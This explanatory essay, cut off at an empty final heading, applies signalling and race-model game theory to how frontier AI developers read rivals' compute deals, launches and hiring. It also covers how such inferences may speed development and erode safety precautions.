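# What frontier AI developers learn from rivals' compute purchases, launches and hiring, and whether it speeds development

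## What rivals can see and what they cannot

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five build large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data to converse, write code and carry out tasks. They need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, to train and run these models. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that these five probably have more compute than any other developers in the world, though not necessarily the best models.

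Frontier AI developers compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors' money, and they keep their strongest models and their plans secret. But data centres are hard to hide, and products have to go on sale. A rival can try to estimate from these how strong the hidden models are, and may then decide to develop faster. How accurate such estimates are and whether they speed up development are separate questions.

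Developers have commercial reasons to care how far along their rivals are. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes the usual advantages of being first. A company that can patent an innovation or keep it secret has the better product for longer, its customers find it inconvenient to switch, and it can secure hardware, data and talent before they become scarce. But a company that comes second can free-ride on the leader's research, and some business scholars think going second is often more profitable. An AI race may also be perpetual, with companies spending to stay ahead of one another and no final prize to win.

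Rank also matters for safety. Speed is worth more to a company that is racing, so Askell and colleagues expect it to spend less on testing and other precautions. If one company cuts back on precautions and moves up in rank, the others have a reason to cut back too. Askell and colleagues add in a note that this can happen even if the companies don't know what their rivals are doing, since each can act on what it expects them to do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe one obstacle in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*: a firm may see little point in holding back because it expects its competitors to carry on regardless. How persuasive a firm finds that reasoning depends partly on what it believes about a rival whose work it can't fully see.

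### What is private and what is visible

Private information is what a developer knows and its rivals do not. The most important part is internal capability, meaning what the developer's unreleased models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a company may build a frontier model for its own research and deploy it only internally. Outsiders cannot try such a model. Training progress is also private. Rivals cannot tell from the outside of a data centre whether a two-month-old training run is going better than its engineers hoped or has stalled. Algorithmic methods are private too, since a developer that learns to train an equally good model on half the chips has little reason to publish its method.

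Internal forecasts are also private, though they can leak. OpenAI internally expected its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), and the figure is now public enough for Epoch AI to cite. "Private" therefore means hard but not impossible for a rival to learn. For AI projects that are being actively hidden, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) falls back on human sources such as spies, leaks and whistleblowers. It rates systems already in public use as relatively easy to gauge, because anyone can interact with and test them.

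The moves that rivals can see are mostly compute purchases, launches and hiring. In April 2026 Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. It has also agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, engineers at every other developer could run their own tests on it. When Meta shifted sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages and delivered soup to them by hand.

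Rivals cannot easily infer a hidden capability from any of this. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick. To judge the quality of OpenAI's next model, a rival would also have to know how much of that compute is used for training rather than serving customers, and how good OpenAI's methods are. The inference is harder still for developers that, unlike OpenAI, have not published their capacity.

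### Signals, indices and cheap talk

The terms for sorting such evidence come from the study of diplomacy. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager, 2016) explains that states can manipulate signals to give a particular impression but cannot do the same with indices such as their population or resources. *Robert Jervis*, a profile by Snyder (2000), describes indices as too costly to fake or too integral to what the actor is.

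For AI companies, a signal is a move or statement that a developer makes at least partly to change what others believe. An index is evidence it gives off unintentionally, such as cooling equipment that anyone can count in an aerial photograph. The distinction isn't perfectly firm, because companies can also manipulate indices, as Jervis recognized. A company that knows about the photographs can put up a larger building to mislead rivals.

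Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, defines cheap talk as messages that do not themselves affect anyone's payoff, whether they are true or false. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener learns nothing from the speaker. The listener learns nothing in any equilibrium if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, or if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A developer telling investors that its next model will be astonishing is close to the second case, since it would like them to believe this whether or not it is true.

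Talk can be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. Two developers have some common ground if both fear a catastrophic accident, but very little when they are bidding for the same customer. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore argue that such talk doesn't generally lead to good outcomes but that people should sometimes believe it. In practice, people do draw conclusions from what others say. Trager found that about half of the inferences in documents British foreign policy elites wrote between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters.

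Other signals are costly, which in game theory means that the sender bears the cost whatever happens next. In Trager's illustration, a signal that costs $100 to send is costly, but one that is free to send is costless even if another player reacts by taking $100 from the sender. A boast that provokes a competitor into poaching the boaster's staff may therefore do the boaster great harm and still be costless in this sense. Snyder treats "cheap talk" and "costly signals" as the current names for Jervis's signals and indices, but the two pairs don't quite match. A chip contract, for example, can cost billions and also be something the buyer very much wants its rivals to notice.

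A single compute purchase can produce a costly signal, cheap talk and an index. Suppose a developer signs a contract for a gigawatt of new capacity. If it meant rivals to notice, the contract is a costly signal, because the developer owes the money however they react. The chief executive's remark that day that the site will train the most powerful model in history is cheap talk. The site itself, including its substation and chillers, is an index. These can conflict, and if construction is a year behind the announced schedule, a rival would do better to judge by the construction.

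Launches and hiring are just as mixed. A developer releases a model mainly for customers, but it may also choose the release date and which benchmark scores to publish with competitors in mind. The model's behavior when a competitor's engineers test it, including its mistakes, is closer to an index. A hint that the company has a far better model in-house is talk. Meta had to spend real money on its pay packages, but Zuckerberg could make the accompanying promise of "industry-leading levels of compute" without spending anything. A job advertisement for an unusual specialism can reveal a plan the company wanted to keep quiet.

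A rival can learn from a developer's compute purchases, launches and hiring, whatever the developer intended. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines its subject broadly enough to cover all three, as any strategic setting in which players can use their opponents' actions to make inferences about hidden information. But even an expensive purchase may reveal little. A developer whose internal model has disappointed may want a gigawatt of computing capacity just as badly as one whose model has done very well. If both place the same order, rivals can't use it to tell them apart, which theorists call "pooling".

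### From move to belief, and from belief to speed

A visible move speeds up a rival's development through information only if it changes what the rival believes and the new belief leads the rival to work faster.

Whether a rival's move changes what a developer believes is a separate question from whether that belief changes how fast the developer works. In an invented example, a developer called Alder signs a huge chip contract, and analysts at its rival, Birch, correctly conclude that Alder will have a much stronger model in eighteen months. But Birch is already running every chip it can get and its researchers are already working weekends, so it does not speed up. In a second example, Alder does nothing new, but a false rumour persuades Birch's board that Alder is about to leap ahead, and the board brings the next training run forward by three months.

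The two links can also both hold when the belief is wrong, for example if Birch reads a routine purchase as proof of a breakthrough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has studied how governments can reveal and assess intentions in AI, worries about such misreadings. It expects the risk of miscalculation to grow as governments and companies compete to deploy more capable systems.

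Developers estimate each other's compute. According to Epoch AI, an internal OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. The memo is good evidence of what OpenAI staff believed about Anthropic's compute, but it isn't evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models, and the estimate alone can't establish that OpenAI acted differently because of it.

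Research on the Cold War has a similar gap. Disputes over Soviet military capabilities dominated the American debate about the Soviet threat, but the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo observes that there has been little study of how far estimates of those capabilities shaped political decisions and how far they reflected them. An AI executive who has already decided to build can likewise cite a competitor as the reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the competitor prompted the decision.

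### What counts as acceleration

A rival's move accelerates a developer if the developer works faster after seeing it than it would have otherwise, and the acceleration is the difference between those two speeds. Seeing the move can also slow a developer down, because one that concludes it is hopelessly behind may ease off, or may wait and copy. Nobody ever observes both speeds. A company that launched three models last year and six this year has sped up compared with its own past, but it might have launched six without seeing a rival's move.

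The comparison assumes that Alder still signs its contract but Birch doesn't know about it. The contract stays in the comparison because a big purchase also leaves fewer chips for other buyers. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% over the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was buying by Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that hurries to sign its own contract because prices are climbing is responding to scarcity, and would have done so without knowing who the other buyers were.

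Informational pressure is the pressure to move faster that comes from a developer's beliefs about its rivals. Other pressures can produce the same behaviour at the same time, so any claim that one developer's move sped up another has to account for them.

Developers have reasons to expand other than rivalry, the most obvious being customer demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast would buy chips even if it had no competitors. Developers also build sooner when they can raise money easily. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for almost $1 trillion a year in 2026. New technical opportunities also reach all developers at roughly the same time. When better chips come on the market, or it becomes clear that models can do useful work as coding agents, several developers will act within weeks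 of each other and seem to be reacting to one another.

The hardest case to classify is that of investors who watch the same news. Suppose Alder launches an impressive product, investors decide that the whole field is worth more, and they offer Birch money, which it spends on a larger training run. Alder's launch made Birch faster, but this is a funding effect because Birch would have had the money even if its own staff had missed the launch. The classification is less clear when the investors make the money conditional on catching up with Alder.

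### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Formal theory can show which assumptions lead to acceleration. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of safety work. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment, mutual restraint is harder to maintain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before the other responds. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but only evidence from real companies can show how long the lag is and whether profits behave as the model assumes.

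Laboratory experiments can supply the missing *v*₀. The experimenter shows a rival's position to some players, hides it from others and compares how fast the two groups go. A weakness of these experiments is that the players are mostly volunteers competing for small sums over an hour or so.

Decisions in other industries and in arms races had real stakes, and historians can sometimes read in open archives what decision-makers believed at the time. These cases only partly resemble AI, however. A government building missiles has no customers, so customer demand is ruled out as an alternative explanation for its decisions, but so is much of what drives an AI company.

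The record of the AI industry concerns the right companies, but there are few of them, they all move at once, and their deliberations are mostly secret. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives an idea of how hard it is to isolate a response. Developers' new models improve most in the skills where the developer lags. A developer can lag because its own last model was weak or because a rival's is strong, so the analysis separates the two, in essence like this:

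new score = ρ × (score of the developer's outgoing model) + δ × (rivals' best score) + fixed terms for each developer and skill, and for each quarter

If developers released stronger models in response to strong rivals, δ would be positive. The estimate is −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, so there is no sign of the effect, although the 95% interval of roughly −0.31 to 0.15 does not rule out a modest one. The design could also miss a response that all developers share, because if they all hurried after the same launch, the term for that quarter would absorb the change. The scores also measure how good a new model was at release, not how soon it was released.

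## When a visible move reveals private information

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the previous section, signs its huge chip contract. Analysts at its rival Birch can learn about Alder's hidden models only if Alder would have been less likely to sign if those models were worse. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this kind of inference succeeds. In his model, the hidden quality is a job applicant's productivity, and the visible move is getting an education.

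### Separating and pooling

Spence's employer can't tell applicants who will produce 1 unit of value from those who will produce 2. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity in the example, but the productive applicants find it easier. An amount y of education costs them y/2, in effort as well as money, and costs the others y. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants don't bother with it if

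2 − y* < 1

and the more productive ones get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, a productive applicant who gets the education nets 1.25 after costs, more than the 1 he would earn without it. A less productive applicant would net only 0.5, so he doesn't get the education. The employer can then infer productivity from education, and each new hire confirms his belief. This is a separating equilibrium, and it is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing what they do. It can still be wasteful. If half the applicants are productive, all would do better if nobody could signal, because each would then earn the average wage of 1.5.

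The same applicants can also pool, meaning that they all choose the same amount of education. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is unproductive and regards everyone else as average. He pays 1 to the first group and 1.5 to the second. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, since even the less productive applicants end up with 1.1 after the cost of education, instead of 1 without it. The employer can't tell the applicants apart, but anyone who got less education would be paid only 1. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable prerequisite that conveys no information. A giant computing cluster could become such a prerequisite if investors assumed that any developer without one was unable to compete.

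A difference in cost is necessary for separation but doesn't guarantee it. If education came only in amounts of 1 and 3 units, the smaller amount would cost too little to distinguish the productive applicants, and the larger would cost them more than they gained from it. Spence also warns that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and education may stop working as a signal. This second problem is the more serious one for compute, which developers buy mainly because it is useful.

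Strong and weak developers pay about the same price for chips, so a purchase can reveal which is which only if they expect to earn different amounts from them. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion. A developer with a breakthrough would earn $12 billion from it, and a developer without one would earn $6 billion. Being thought strong is worth another $2 billion to either, because it helps attract investors and recruits. Only the strong developer buys, because the weak one would lose $2 billion even if everyone thought it was strong. But if demand for AI rises and each could earn $5 billion more from the cluster, the weak developer would make a $1 billion profit even if nobody thought it was strong. Both would then buy, and rivals couldn't tell them apart by the purchase.

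Birch's job is harder than that of the employer in Spence's model, because the applicant wants to impress the employer, whereas Birch is closer to an eavesdropper. Alder may want investors to think it has a breakthrough and Birch to think it has nothing special, but it can't show investors the contract while hiding it from Birch. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes the general point that the same public signal can mean different things to different receivers.

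The employer also corrects his beliefs as he hires many people and finds out how productive they are. Birch sees only a handful of giant clusters and may never find out how good Alder's internal model was when Alder ordered one. However, Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, while frontier developers deal with the same investors and suppliers year after year. A developer that bluffs about its progress may have trouble getting people to believe it next time.

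### How far a purchase should change a rival's mind

Most real moves fall between full separation and full pooling. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives how much beliefs should change.

Suppose Birch starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Alder has a breakthrough. It believes Alder would buy a giant cluster 90% of the time if it had one and 10% of the time if it didn't. Imagine 100 such situations. Alder has a breakthrough in 30 of them and buys in 27. It has no breakthrough in the other 70 and buys in 7. So 27 of the 34 purchases come with a breakthrough, and when Birch sees a purchase it should raise its estimate from 30% to about 79%. As a formula:

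(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Now suppose Alder would buy 60% of the time even without a breakthrough. Then it buys in 42 of those 70 situations, so only 27 of the 69 purchases come with a breakthrough, and Birch should raise its estimate to just 39%. Alder's chance of buying after a breakthrough hasn't changed, but the purchase is weaker evidence because Alder would so often have bought anyway.

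In the second case, Birch would learn more from Alder not buying than from a purchase, because purchases are common. Alder has a breakthrough in only 3 of the 31 situations without a purchase, so Birch's estimate should drop by 20 points, to about 10%. After a purchase, it should rise by 9 points.

Booming demand and easy finance push the industry towards the second case. A developer with an ordinary model can then fill a new data centre with paying users, and can raise the money for it without proving that it has anything special. A loan might be more informative than the cluster it pays for if the lender insisted on seeing the unreleased model first and turned weak developers away. But a lender who is mainly counting on growth in the sector will finance both strong and weak developers.

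*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the technology giants' spending on AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast that transformative capabilities are coming, with "skin in the game" that earlier waves of enthusiasm lacked. It then gives two reasons for caution. Firms may be spending because falling behind a competitor would be catastrophic, whether or not they think the technology is imminent. And a few very large companies hold the capital and have few comparably attractive places to invest it. Both reasons apply to a developer with no breakthrough, so both raise the probability that such a developer would make the visible move anyway, which was 10% in the first example and 60% in the second.

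Birch's analysts could easily get this figure wrong, because nothing about the purchase itself would show them that the figure had changed. If they learned what a giant purchase means when such purchases were rare, and kept using 10% after the figure had risen to 60%, they would be 79% confident when they should be 39% confident.

They could also look for more evidence. Suppose Alder buys a cluster, brings a launch forward and hires many people, and each of these is one and a half times as likely with a breakthrough as without, like the purchase in the second case. If the three are independent, Birch's estimate should rise from 30% to about 59%. But they probably aren't independent, because a large funding round could produce all three in the same quarter. Birch would then be counting one piece of news three times.

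### Four ways for a move to be costly

Political scientists classify costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does afterwards. James Fearon described two kinds in 1997, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two distinctions produce four kinds and described the other two.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
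|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it breaks its word | A public promise |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, as a sign of readiness to fight |

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the four kinds to study a problem between governments, in which the United States is about to acquire AI that could overwhelm any adversary. An adversary must decide whether to start a preventive war first. The United States knows whether it would use its advantage to threaten the adversary's survival ("aggressive") or not ("restrained"), but the adversary doesn't. The United States first sends a costly signal of restraint, and the adversary then fights or waits. If the adversary waits, the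 United States gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Sunk costs fail as signals in this game, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the war is worth −10 to the United States, and exploiting the advantage is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive government would accept a loss of up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then exploit its advantage. It can therefore match any signal a restrained government would send. This is Spence's condition in reverse, since the move is more worthwhile for the type that wants to hide. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, because the government incurs them however it behaves.

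Tying hands can keep the peace without revealing which type the government is. If the United States would lose at least 50 by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive government leaves the adversary alone. Both types send the signal, so the adversary learns nothing about American intentions, but it doesn't need to. Reducible costs work in the same way. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. In either case, the two types separate only on the odd assumption that an aggressive government would rather fight a war now than hold an advantage and not use it.

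Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be large enough, because the gains from overwhelming power might far exceed any loss of reputation. They also show that a signal of restraint can fail if the government sending it might later turn aggressive. The adversary stays peaceful only while the chance of that change is below its loss from war divided by its loss from being overwhelmed. If those losses are 10 and 100, a risk above 10% is enough for war. Patell and Guest find restraint more feasible when the adversary is unsure whether the United States will gain overwhelming power, since partial reassurance may then be enough.

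These results don't carry over directly, because the game concerns a government's intentions and a chip order is evidence about a company's abilities. But the failure of sunk costs depended on which type gains more from being believed, and that question also applies to AI developers. A struggling developer that needs its next funding round to survive may gain more from looking strong than a successful one, and may be willing to spend more on it. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* also cautions that commercial actors may think about the costs of signalling differently from governments. A developer whose investors welcome every expansion may not see a $10 billion commitment as a cost.

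What a rival can infer from a commitment to buy compute depends on its exit terms. A cloud contract that the customer can cancel has instalment costs, which Quek warns may never be fully paid. A weak developer could announce $10 billion of computing over five years, gain $2 billion from being thought strong, and cancel after six months having paid $1 billion. A $3 billion exit fee would make the bluff unprofitable. It would tie the developer's hands, which is Quek's remedy for this problem. Rivals who see the headline value but not the exit terms can't tell which kind of contract it is.

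A data centre that the developer owns is closest to a sunk cost, but only once it is built. Quek notes that when the United States announces a foreign base, it commits itself only to future costs, and that the sunk cost comes with construction. The same is true when a developer announces a data centre and then builds it. Even after construction, the owner may recover much of the money by renting out the site, as xAI did with Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A finished data centre is therefore good evidence that someone expects to use a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that its owner has a good model.

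High resale prices make chip purchases less informative. If the weak developer in the earlier example can resell its $10 billion of chips for $9 billion, a bluff costs it $1 billion and gains it $2 billion. Resellable chips resemble a reducible cost, such as a state's spending on bomb shelters. But the state recovers part of its spending by going to war, since it then suffers fewer casualties, and this makes its threat more believable. A developer recovers its money by selling the chips, which it would do if its plans had failed.

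Revenue from using the chips is a better kind of refund, because a developer with a stronger model should earn more of it. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high.

### What silence reveals

Developers can also publish what they know. According to a well-known argument, developers who can prove their claims will end up publishing nearly everything, because others will take silence as a sign of bad news.

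Suppose five developers have unreleased models that would score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test. Each can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If all five stayed silent, outsiders would assume that each had the average score, 70, so the developers with 80 and 90 would gain by publishing. The three still silent would then average 60, so the developer with 70 would publish too. The remaining two would average 55, so the developer with 60 would publish, and outsiders could work out that the last one had 50. Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that everybody knows the developers have scores to publish, that publishing has no drawback apart from revealing the score, and that every developer wants to look as strong as possible.

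At the frontier the last two conditions often fail, because disclosure can help rivals. Rivals learn from a startling score that a difficult thing is possible, and the accompanying details may show them how to do it. If the developer with 90 stays silent for this reason, the developers with 80 and 70 still publish, but the developer with 60 is now better off keeping quiet, because the silent group of 50, 60 and 90 has an average of about 67. Outsiders can then no longer tell whether a silent developer is behind the others or ahead of them.

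*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) shows that what a firm can infer from a rival's silence can also change during a race. In the model, two firms work on a two-stage project, and neither knows whether the first stage is solvable. A firm that solves it can announce the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to start on the second stage. The firm can instead keep quiet and work on the second stage alone, but it may have to share the first reward if the rival also finds the solution. Working on the first stage costs money, and either firm can quit without the other noticing.

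In the only symmetric equilibrium, each firm announces an early success, conceals a later one and quits if it hasn't succeeded by a certain date. Early on, the rival still has plenty of time to find the solution itself, so it makes sense to announce and take the reward. Close to the quitting date, the rival is about to drop out, and an announcement would keep it going.

In one of Song and Zhao's numerical examples, the firms start with an 80% belief that the first stage is solvable. They announce successes up to time 0.103, then conceal them until 0.294, when firms that have found nothing quit. Silence therefore shows that a rival has found nothing until 0.103, but after that the rival may be hiding a success. By their formulas, a firm that has found nothing by 0.294 still puts the chance that the first stage is solvable at about 73%, and the chance that its silent rival has already solved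 it at about 12%.

This uncertainty affects how long the firms keep trying. In that example, the two firms spend a combined 0.588 units of time on research before giving up, while a single firm with no competitor would spend 0.693. They quit early because research is expensive and each worries that its rival has already succeeded. When Song and Zhao cut the cost of research from 0.8 to 0.2, the two firms' combined time slightly exceeds the single firm's, at 3.074 against 2.996. Each firm can't be sure that its rival has failed, so it loses confidence in the project more slowly.

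Earlier models suggested that one firm's success always helps its rival, by showing that the problem is solvable or by passing on the solution. Song and Zhao point out that this depends on the rival finding out. Whether firms disclose first and withhold later, or the reverse, also depends on a model's assumptions. Song and Zhao contrast their result with a model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, in which a discovery becomes more valuable as its owner works on it, so firms keep it secret until it is mature. This resembles a developer improving a model before launch. Song and Zhao's reason for late secrecy matters most when a rival is close to giving up, which may be true of a small laboratory but seems very unlikely for Google.

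### Why rivals may not believe a warning

A developer may also want to disclose something alarming, such as evidence that the next generation of models will be dangerous. Rivals have reason to be suspicious, because a warning that slows everyone else down helps the company that issues it.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyses this problem for two AI laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. If a laboratory suspects that its rival has inflated the risk, it will not act on the rival's evidence. A laboratory that shares only its most frightening results, hoping to convey how severe the danger is, can make this worse by undermining trust in shared evidence.

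Birch can interpret a warning from Alder much as it interpreted the cluster. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 30% chance of real danger. Suppose it also thinks Alder would issue the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because Alder wants Birch to slow down. The warning should then raise Birch's estimate to only 39%, even if Alder is telling the truth.

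The model also includes a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories afraid of losing their place in the race set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated safety work. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. But a rival in that position would probably have discovered the danger soon anyway, which makes these warnings less useful as early warnings. The developer furthest ahead may see a danger first and have the most trouble convincing anyone.

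### Copying a rival that may know something

When Birch can't check what Alder knows, it may copy what Alder does. This can be sensible if Alder has run experiments that Birch hasn't, because Alder's purchase reflects some of what it learned. But when several developers reason like this, they can all make the same mistake. Economists call this pattern an information cascade or herding.

Suppose five developers decide in turn whether to buy a much larger cluster, and each can see what the earlier ones did. The cluster is a bad investment, but each developer initially thinks it is as likely to be good as bad. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. There is a 9% chance that the first two tests are both wrong, in which case the first two developers buy. Suppose the third developer's test is then correctly unfavourable. Each earlier purchase suggests a favourable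 test, and two favourable tests outweigh one unfavourable one, so the third developer buys too. The fourth and fifth do the same, whatever their own tests show.

All five developers have now bought the larger cluster because of two mistaken tests. The third, fourth and fifth purchases contain no new information, because those developers would have bought whatever their own tests showed. Two favourable tests justify about 84% confidence that the cluster is worthwhile, but an outsider who counts the purchases as five independent endorsements will be almost 99% confident. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, one convincing public result against the cluster could end it, but until then each purchase makes the mistaken view look better supported.

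A developer may also copy a rival's purchase while doubting that the rival has a breakthrough. Suppose it would cost Birch $10 billion to match Alder's cluster, and that Birch would lose $30 billion if Alder had a breakthrough and Birch hadn't matched it. When Birch puts the chance of a breakthrough at 30%, its expected loss from doing nothing is $9 billion, so it doesn't buy. After it sees Alder's purchase and raises its estimate to 39%, the expected loss is $11.7 billion, so it buys, even though it still thinks Alder probably has no breakthrough. But a third developer sees only that two well-informed companies have made the same purchase, and it may take Birch's as confirmation that Alder had good reason to buy.

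## Race models in which capabilities are hidden or known

Once Birch has an estimate of how strong Alder is, it has to decide how hard to race. In the simplest models of this decision, which are one-shot, each competitor chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and then one of them wins. These models leave out most of what happens in a real race, but they let researchers compare the results of the same race when capabilities are hidden and when they are known.

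### A race between skill and risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

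score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

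The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, differences in skill will usually be much bigger than 1. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes them all.

Armstrong and colleagues then find the equilibrium safety levels under three assumptions about what the teams know. The arithmetic is easiest with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

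Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same safety level, and each has an even chance of winning. If one gives up a percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. Starting from complete safety, the gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is 0. In general, two teams in this position choose a safety level of μ/(2e) or 1, whichever is lower.

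If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, in equilibrium a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to 1. A strong team will probably win even if it takes precautions, while a weak team can win only if its rival is weaker still, so it takes more risk. When the enmity e is 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 1.33 when both teams are random, so its average safety level is 0.67 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

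If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its capability lead over the other team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the safety level is about 0.58, so the risk is about 42%.

The same formulas give the risks for other races:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
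|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The paper is best known for the pattern in the first row, where each increase in knowledge makes a disaster more likely. Its abstract states this as a general result, and its introduction calls it an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm. The second row is an exception. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. The exception covers a fair range of values. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas make public knowledge safer for every μ below about 1.67.

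In every case modelled, the race is safest when developers don't know any team's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this condition, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers in 2026 can no longer be in it because they can test their own unreleased models, so safety now depends on whether they also know about their rivals' models.

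### Why close competitors cut safety

When capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose enmity is 0.5, and Alder's capability exceeds Birch's by 0.2. If Alder chooses a safety level of 0.6, Birch can win by choosing a level just under 0.4. Birch's payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with half of 0.6, or 0.3, if it let Alder win. So Birch races, and Alder has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Alder is secure only once it lowers its safety level to 0.4, because Birch would then need a level below 0.2 to win, and its payoff would be no higher than the 0.2 it gets if Alder wins.

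If the lead were 0.05 instead of 0.2, Alder could maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and its victory would end in disaster 90% of the time. This would be true even if both developers were highly capable, because only the gap between their capabilities matters.

The effect of learning about a rival therefore depends on what a developer learns. In the first row of the table, for example, if Alder has a capability of 1.5 and knows nothing about Birch, it chooses a safety level of 0.75. If both developers' capabilities become public, Alder cuts its safety level to 0.1 when Birch's capability is 1.4, but raises it to 1 when Birch's is 0.3. The 42% in the table is an average over both kinds of pairs.

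This also explains the third row, where skill matters a great deal and public knowledge is about seven times as dangerous as private knowledge. With private knowledge, a winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. With public knowledge, a winner takes big risks whenever its rival is close behind. Doubling μ cuts the chance that both teams are weak by three quarters, but cuts the chance that they are close by only about half.

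Adding competitors always makes the race more dangerous when no team knows any capabilities, or when all capabilities are public. In the fourth row, which has five teams, the risk is at least 60% whatever the teams know, so the number of competitors matters more than the information. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk if μ is high, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

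Two evenly placed teams would also have higher expected payoffs if they could agree to stay ignorant of capabilities, though the model doesn't let them choose what they know. In the first row, each team's expected payoff is 0.50 if neither team knows any capabilities, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.29 if both are public.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

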